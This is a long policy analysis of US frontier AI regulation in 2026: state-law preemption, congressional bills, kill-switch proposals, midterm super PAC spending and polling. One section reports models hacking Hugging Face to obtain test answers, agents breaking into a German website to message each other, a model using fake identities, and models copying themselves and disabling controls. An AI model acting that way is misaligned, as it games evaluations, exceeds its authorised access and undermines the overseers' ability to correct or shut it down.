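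A Minnesota case has gone better for the states so far. In July xAI challenged the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, a law that carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it was signed before suing, and the company appealed on 4 September (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The central issue in that case is freedom of speech. Neither suit has tested whether existing federal law preempts state AI laws, and neither concerns frontier safety.

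The threat to withhold broadband money, about $21 billion left over after states planned their networks, has also moved slowly. The NTIA was due to explain by 11 March which states might lose their share, but it postponed the guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In July, Dunne still described withholding the funds as a possibility.

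The order's threats may still have influenced states without being carried out. Dunne credits the order with helping to roll back or narrow legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Trump's share of the credit is unclear, since Polis had had doubts about Colorado's law since he signed the original in 2024. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, but with narrower bills than before. State attorneys general can also use laws that don't mention AI. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Preempting AI laws might not stop such suits, which rest on ordinary consumer protection law.

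### Whether large states can set a national standard

Some AI companies now accept state laws as long as the laws are similar. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism". He told reporters in May that if enough large states agreed, "you would de facto create a national standard" (Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill that week, even as rival super PACs aligned with them spent millions on candidates who would shape AI law.

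Dunne expects developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, much as many companies applied Europe's privacy rules worldwide instead of running separate systems. This is plausible for safety frameworks, because a company writes one framework for a model, and anyone anywhere can read it once the company publishes it in California. It is also plausible for Illinois audits, because the auditor examines practices that do not vary by state.

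But states may be able to set a national standard only where companies are willing to accept it. The stricter proposals failed, and CSIS observes that the laws that passed mostly reflect what the industry already did. If a state tried to delay releases or cap training, developers would have much more reason to sue, to withhold a model from that state or to lobby Congress for preemption. State requirements could also diverge, since New York's new office can add reporting duties that California does not have.

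### The case for preemption and the case against it

The best argument for a single federal rule is that frontier AI is a national matter. Developers sell the same model in every state, so California's legislature can in effect make rules for people who never voted for it. The worst risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, concern national security, and the federal government has the classified information needed to judge them. Uniform rules would also make it easier for the United States to negotiate, because a president could tell other governments what American companies must do without listing exceptions by state. Speaker Mike Johnson says that the period of American leadership in AI "will not stay open indefinitely".

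Supporters also say that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups most. This is a reasonable concern about state AI legislation in general, since Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. It applies much less to the frontier laws, because their main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue and the laws share most of their definitions. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes this quickly.

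Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has nothing to replace them with. If it preempted them now, even the duty to publish a safety plan would disappear, and Americans would depend on the White House accord and the companies' goodwill. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has opposed each of the administration's moves, arguing that only Congress can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). CSIS argues that states have tested which rules work and that Congress can copy those.

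State laws also make a federal bargain possible. The analysis on Lieu's website suggests that Republicans and the industry might make real concessions to escape a growing patchwork of rules. If Congress granted preemption without getting safety rules in return, supporters of regulation would have little left to trade. This objection seems stronger than the argument from competitiveness, at least for the frontier laws, because no one has shown that publishing a safety framework slows American developers down. The objection would be weaker against a federal law as strict as the state laws, because the federal law could cover every developer in the country and include powers over exports and intelligence that no state has.

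### What states can agree with foreign governments

Article I of the Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any other "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. California could not bind itself to Britain or China to keep SB 53 in force, and it does not control exports or immigration, so it could not offer concessions on either in return.

States have more room for informal cooperation. California has signed non-binding memoranda on climate with Chinese ministries, and a similar one on AI could cover research, testing methods or the format of incident reports. States can also align their laws with foreign ones without making any commitment. California and Quebec linked their carbon permit markets this way, and each kept its own rules and the right to leave. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that the arrangement was an unlawful treaty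 or compact, but a federal court rejected both claims in 2020. On the same basis, a state could probably accept a safety report written for European regulators.

A president could also use an international agreement against state laws. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with policy the president had set through executive agreements with Germany and other countries. If Trump signed a binding agreement with allies that favoured light regulation of AI, the Justice Department might have a better argument against SB 53 than the December order provides. The case would still be difficult, because presidents have long settled wartime claims on their own authority but have no history of regulating software companies that way. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also refused to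 let a president enforce a treaty obligation against a state when Congress had not passed a law to implement it.

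## The frontier AI bills in Congress

In the summer of 2026, frontier models broke into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, according to Semafor. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities during a test. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and used it to post messages to one another, and that company officials had known for weeks (Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The following week, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks.

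These events moved individual members of Congress more than their leaders. On 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. Semafor doubts that a switch would be enough, because models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable such controls.

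President Trump was unmoved, and on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws only after a crisis, as it did on infrastructure and semiconductors after the pandemic. The summer's incidents were evidently not a serious enough crisis to prompt such a law.

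### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most powerful AI systems, which the bill defines by the computing used to train them. Developers would have to send the department information about a new system before deploying it, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). PYMNTS (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a system until it met the programme's criteria.

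The penalties are much heavier than those in the state laws. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million for each day a developer fails to comply, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Energy Department is a reasonable choice of tester, given its existing work on nuclear risks from AI, but it has less experience with the loss-of-control incidents that the programme would also track.

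In mid-September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The bill, which had been referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, did not get a vote. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was working on a different bill. Legisletter still lists the referral as the latest action on the senators' bill.

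In a newspaper article on 29 September, Hawley called for mandatory testing before deployment. At a hearing the next day, he proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with the White House and much of his party.

Cruz's own bill looked more likely to pass, because he was negotiating it with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators, apparently of the same bill, that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden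 state AI laws.

By the end of the month these talks had stalled. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the two parties had not agreed on a text and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The draft's blocking power suggests that some Republican leaders would accept more than a transparency law, though they wanted preemption in return.

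### One objection on 29 September

On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried a faster route by asking the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a bill passes immediately and without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The Senate handles much of its routine business this way because cloture can take days of floor time. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate before it left Washington.

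Warner's AI bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Under the June executive order, access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days.

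Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

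Cruz's objection to the haste was reasonable, because the bill had no number yet and had not been through a committee. Warner answered that he had "pared down" the text as far as possible and that every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the largest initial public offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Warner probably did not expect to win, but his request made Cruz state his terms in public.

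Other senators saw little chance of passing a full AI law. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent in mid-September for a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. He said anything larger "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Congress had no timetable for voting on his bill, Hawley's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

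### Eleven bills that did not reach the House floor

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but by 17 September the majority's leaders had not brought any of them up for a vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Speaker Mike Johnson's opposition is the most likely reason. On 13 September he said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but he did not. After lunch at the White House on 29 September, he promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and praised the companies' own principles.

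Leaders also had reason to wait because little time was left in the legislative year. On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, and members still disagreed about AI within their own parties as well as across them (Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). But lack of time does not fully explain the delay. On 16 September the House passed a bill about who pays for the power data centres use, so its leaders could find time for an AI-related subject when they wanted to.

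Any of the eleven bills that Congress does not pass before 3 January will lapse. Committee approval may still help a bill in the next Congress, because sponsors can reintroduce a text that members have already amended and debated.

### Three proposals for a federal regulator

By early December, sponsors had put forward three fuller proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

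The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The kill switch bill was introduced the same day, but the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published in June, before OpenAI's disclosure. The original version placed heavier duties on larger developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

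It also contained a compromise on preemption. Federal rules would have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but states would mostly have kept control over how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version does not preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

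Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. It would set up a licensing system that bars the sale of advanced models without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

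The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later, but have not yet formally introduced the bill. In the table, a dash means that Hashim and colleagues describe no provision on that point.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
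|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes, if it is dangerous | Yes; every release needs approval | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
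| Limits on capability growth | No direct limits | No direct limits | CAISI could require them |
| Liability | — | — | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Start dates | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
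| Republican backers | None formally | None | Celeste Maloy |

SAFE goes furthest because it covers development as well as release. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. Models would also have to meet government safety standards, whereas FRONTIER has no binding federal standards.

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. CAISI could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on the inputs used to develop a frontier model. Computing power is the most obvious such input, so this clause could support the cap on training that no existing statute clearly allows. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think it could use that power to ban fully automated AI research. But the clause doesn't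 require CAISI to act, so an administration that disliked limits could choose not to impose them.

Government and independent testers both have drawbacks. Government evaluators can use classified information and do not depend on a developer for their fees, but CAISI would have to recruit people whom the companies also want to hire and station them at several companies at once. Independent organisations could start with the staff they already have. But they would need the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest that the White House accord lacks, or developers would choose the most lenient tester.

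### The main objections and the sponsors' replies

Cruz's complaint about concentrated power applies to these bills at least as much as to Warner's. A commerce secretary who can block models could favour one company over another, and MONITOR would let the government decide on every release. Jacobs answers that SAFE's emergency authority is "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promises due process but doesn't explain how it would work.

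In June, the Commerce Department cut off two of Anthropic's models with a letter that gave no reasons. A statute could limit that power by setting a standard for blocking a model and creating a right of appeal. It could also let the secretary block a model for a few days but require a court to approve anything longer. That would meet Cruz's wish for independent judges and slow the government less than requiring a judge's approval first.

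Johnson and Cruz both argue that regulation would help China. Sponsors reply that the bills leave most of the industry alone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, said it covered only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. This answers the worry about start-ups, but those companies are the ones competing with China. Maloy argues more simply that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. How much this would delay developers depends mostly on how long the tests take. A 45-day wait, as in Warner's bill, would be hard for a company to shorten, even if its Chinese competitors faced no wait.

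The three current proposals avoid the sweeping preemption of state laws in FRONTIER's predecessor, which satisfies one group of critics but makes the bills less attractive to Cruz and the White House. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that its preemption made it worse than nothing as written. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

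Safety advocates worry more that Congress will pass something weak and then lose interest. One safety group told Roll Call in June that FRONTIER's predecessor did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter law in November. A senator can therefore learn little from a developer's support for "regulation" until the developer endorses a particular text.

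SAFE's liability rules will probably meet the most resistance from companies. A developer would have to pay for harm it did not intend and perhaps could not have predicted. Supporters of such rules usually argue that the developer is better placed than a third party to prevent the harm or insure against it. Liability also pressures companies to prevent harms that the regulator does not yet know to test for. Hawley wants similar rules, so liability is one of the few strong measures with a Republican supporter in the Senate.

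### Committees in the new Congress

Democrats will decide in January which committees handle AI, and several have a claim. In the House, Energy and Commerce oversees much business regulation, Science oversees CAISI's parent institute, Judiciary handles liability, and Foreign Affairs handles export controls. The speaker can refer one bill to several committees, and SAFE overlaps with the work of at least three. Beyer says the sponsors are already consulting the "committees of jurisdiction".

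To get around this, Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. The House sets up select committees for particular subjects, and their usefulness depends on the powers it gives them. The climate committee that Democrats created in 2019 could investigate and make recommendations, but could not send bills to the floor. In 2002, by contrast, the House had a select committee combine the regular committees' proposals into the bill that created the Homeland Security Department.

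A committee on the 2019 model would train members and hold hearings, but the regular committees would still have to write the law. A committee on the 2002 model could put testing, liability and export powers into a single bill. Committee chairs rarely like giving up control over a prominent subject, so the 2019 kind would be easier to create. It might also give leaders an excuse to delay legislation until it issued its report.

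The Senate has a similar division. Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Commerce Committee, even though the bill relies on the Energy Department. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, is in line to replace Cruz as chair, which would end his control over hearings and committee votes. Like any senator, he could still object to unanimous consent, so a serious bill will need floor time and cloture.

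Democrats also have to choose among their own proposals. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of competing plans before the election and a fear that Republicans would force through their own bill in the lame-duck session. That session is nearly over, and unless Congress acts in December, the sponsors of all three proposals will start again in January with new texts that have had no hearings.

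### Four Republicans and a president

If every Democrat votes yes, cloture will need four Republican votes. Four Republicans who will be in the next Senate (Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune) have publicly worked on AI safety legislation, but they want different things. Hawley supports mandatory testing and liability. Kennedy has proposed a shutdown switch that the companies would control. Cruz and Thune have been negotiating a bill that would apparently override state laws. Only Hawley's position is close to the three current proposals, and he has not endorsed any of them.

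A narrower bill might more easily reach four. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs House Energy and Commerce until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A shutdown requirement with incident reporting would probably attract more Republicans than SAFE, but it would do much less to control how developers train their models.

The president may be harder to win over than the four senators. Trump has called AI's most serious dangers a hoax, and none of the three bills includes the preemption of state rules he wants. But the accord he signed in September left room for a later law, and his officials already review models before release. He might sign a bill that made those practices mandatory and gave companies relief from state rules, but that relief could lose Democratic votes. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take eleven Republican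 senators and about 30 House Republicans, far more than have backed any of these proposals.

Even if SAFE passes, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". By comparison, less than six months passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos and the White House accord. If Trump signed SAFE in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month he leaves office, and his successor would decide how firmly to apply it.

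Some delay is hard to avoid because the regulator would have to hire evaluators and write standards before it could enforce them. The emergency orders would cover part of that period, since the commerce secretary could issue them almost immediately. Congress could shorten the rest by starting the simplest duties first. Incident reporting needs little more than a secure office to receive the reports, and the largest developers already have to file such reports in California.

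### What an American negotiator could offer

The SAFE sponsors' announcement does not mention negotiations with other governments or rules for foreign developers, although Beyer calls the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world". Hashim and colleagues describe no such provisions in any of the three proposals. Congress could apply a licensing rule to foreign companies that sell models in the United States, much as the European Union applies its AI Act to American companies. The rule would be much harder to enforce against a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it would not control how a company trained a model in China.

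The domestic powers could still give a president something to bargain with, the most valuable being SAFE's limits on capability growth and on the inputs to development. If a president agreed with China to cap the size of training runs, CAISI could order American developers to comply, and those that didn't would face civil penalties.

Government evaluators inside the companies would help with verification by telling the US government whether a developer was keeping within the limit. The Chinese government would want its own evidence, such as records from data centres or visits by inspectors from both countries. None of the three proposals seems to provide for foreign inspectors, so admitting them would take another statute, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

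Under MONITOR, the United States could make a narrower promise about release. The two governments could each agree to block the release of any model that failed a shared test for help with biological weapons, and the American regulator could do so by refusing approval. This fits the exchange on testing that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described before the Shenzhen summit. The promise would not cover models that companies use only internally. FRONTIER's blocking power might support a similar promise, but without binding federal standards, an American negotiator would find it harder to specify in advance which models the government would stop.

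Mandatory incident reports would be useful soonest, because they would give the US government information to share through the incident channel with China. Without them, officials might wait a long time to learn of an incident, as OpenAI's silence about the German website shows. Warner's 72-hour deadline would let officials warn China while the warning was still useful. The president could use the reports this way without a new treaty, though companies would want assurances that the warnings would not reveal how to exploit their models.

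China could reasonably ask how long any of these limits would last. SAFE lets CAISI set limits on development, and a later director could relax them without a vote in Congress unless the final text prevents it. Congress could make the offer more dependable by requiring CAISI to keep an agreed cap in force for as long as the president certifies that China is keeping its own.

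## Money and public opinion in the 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections cut the number of Republican senators needed to end debate on an AI bill from thirteen to four. That makes a federal AI law more feasible, but AI probably had little to do with the change. Donors on both sides of the AI debate spent tens of millions of dollars, mostly in primaries and safe seats. Polls found that large majorities favoured regulation, but in one September survey AI ranked last among the issues voters cared about.

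### Two networks of donors

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two rival networks dominated this spending, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

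| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | A few months later |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) and others |
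| Largest primary effort | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in New York | About $15 million for Bores |

Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raises a very large fund, spends it against politicians who want to regulate the industry, and rewards friendly ones in both parties. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the AI industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push for them.

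### New York and South Carolina

Bores was an obvious target because he had co-written the RAISE Act as a member of New York's state assembly. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this contest, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

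The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner did not oppose regulation either. It is unclear how much the group's money affected the result, because Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting the losing candidate. The contest still gave other politicians a reason to be careful, since few of them could count on a rival network spending $15 million to defend them.

Both networks then pulled back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The campaign-finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres.

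The main exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

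### Why the win rates mislead

Super PACs like to publish the share of their candidates who won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how they can inflate it by spending modest sums on candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, for which she gives the most detailed figures, got the result it wanted in all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She finds the same pattern for crypto and AI super PACs combined. They never lost a safe race, but most of what they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

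The primaries show the same distortion. *Election results*, a page of White's spending tracker that also combines the two industries, shows that the super PACs achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91 percent). But only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side, because they lost some of the races where they spent the most.

Money spent in safe seats can't change who wins, but it may still help donors, because the winner will sit in the next Congress and may remember who helped. If donors mainly wanted access to legislators, a defeat in South Carolina matters less to them than news coverage has made it seem.

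### The national swing

In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, including those Public First had backed as friends of regulation, according to a Fortune tally reported by Stan. This is hard to reconcile with Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". If voters had been punishing opponents of AI safety, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better.

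A simpler explanation for Graham's loss in South Carolina is that it was a bad year for Republicans. *Democrats win Senate majority for Trump's final two years* (Sivak, 2026) reports that polls showed almost a dozen Republican Senate seats were competitive by Election Day. Democrats also won Senate seats in Alaska, Kansas and Texas. Even a much larger sum might not have saved Graham, since the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and he still won.

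AI may still have added to the swing through data centres, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. The best evidence of this anger comes from ballot measures, which carry no party labels. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. These votes were as much about land, power and water as about AI, and a senator could respond by opposing the construction of a data centre without regulating frontier models.

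### What Americans say about rules and speed

The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 24 and 27 September with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In the survey, 91 percent said it was important that the United States "establish guardrails for AI systems", with 74 percent calling it very important and 17 percent somewhat important.

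"Guardrails" could mean anything from protecting children to capping training runs, so the result shows little more than that people want some rules. Another question in the same poll is more useful because it mentions a tradeoff. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose among four views on the pace of AI development. Forty-seven percent chose to slow down, and 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that a poll earlier that month also found more support for slowing than for stopping.

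*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a somewhat smaller majority from a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership with the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The survey asked whether the pace was wrong, and it is easier to agree that it is than to support a government order to change it.

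### Treaties and trust in China

Pollsters have asked much less about international agreements. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to covering them. The institute, whose surveys campaigners for regulation often cite, questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. Fifty-five percent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, support was 49 percent, their lowest for any of the fifteen measures the institute compared by party, while 83 percent of Republicans supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

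Support for a treaty may depend on what it bans. In August 2025, majorities in both parties favoured an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. International scientific bodies were among respondents' top choices to make such decisions, a preference that differs considerably from the administration's view of global governance.

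An agreement with China is harder to sell. In June 2024, America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling group, asked voters how much they trusted China's ruling party to keep any international agreement that would "put limits on the development of AI". About three quarters had no trust at all, as did 86 percent of the most committed Republican voters. The survey is old, and the US and Chinese presidents have met several times since. It also measured trust in China's promises, which would matter less under an agreement with good verification. Still, Republican senators could cite the result as a reason to vote against a deal.

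### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked several questions in more than one form, which makes it possible to see how much the alternative matters.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 66% | 21% |
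| The same ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the same ban on more powerful AI is 63 percent or 21 percent, depending on which alternatives respondents are offered. A campaigner could truthfully report either number. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of having no rules at all, which seems right.

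Poll results also depend on whether respondents can give a neutral answer. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent opposed a new data centre in their area and 30 percent were neutral. Quinnipiac found 65 percent opposed in March and 72 percent by September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Many people counted as opponents in one poll may have no firm opinion.

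So far, majorities have favored caution on AI even when pollsters mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll chose a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. People do care about the race when asked about it separately. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important, while 81 percent put safety before innovation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a smaller share in an AP-NORC poll, where slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

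A harder test of public support would be a rule that slowed American companies but not Chinese ones. Opponents would describe a treaty that way in a Senate debate, but the wording "even if it slows down AI development" does not mention China.

Concern about jobs pushes opinion the other way. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as human control. The guardrails that made data centres acceptable in the AI Policy Institute's question included worker retraining as well as safety rules, so the result doesn't show which of the two persuaded people. A politician could probably gain more support for an AI bill by adding provisions on jobs, though it might lose Republicans. In the Annenberg survey, 50 percent of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans.

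### Agreeing with a rule and voting on it

A voter can support AI regulation and still choose a candidate for other reasons, such as prices, immigration or party loyalty. Political scientists use the term "salience" for the weight a voter gives to an issue. Legislators risk little by ignoring a popular measure with low salience, because few people will vote against them over it.

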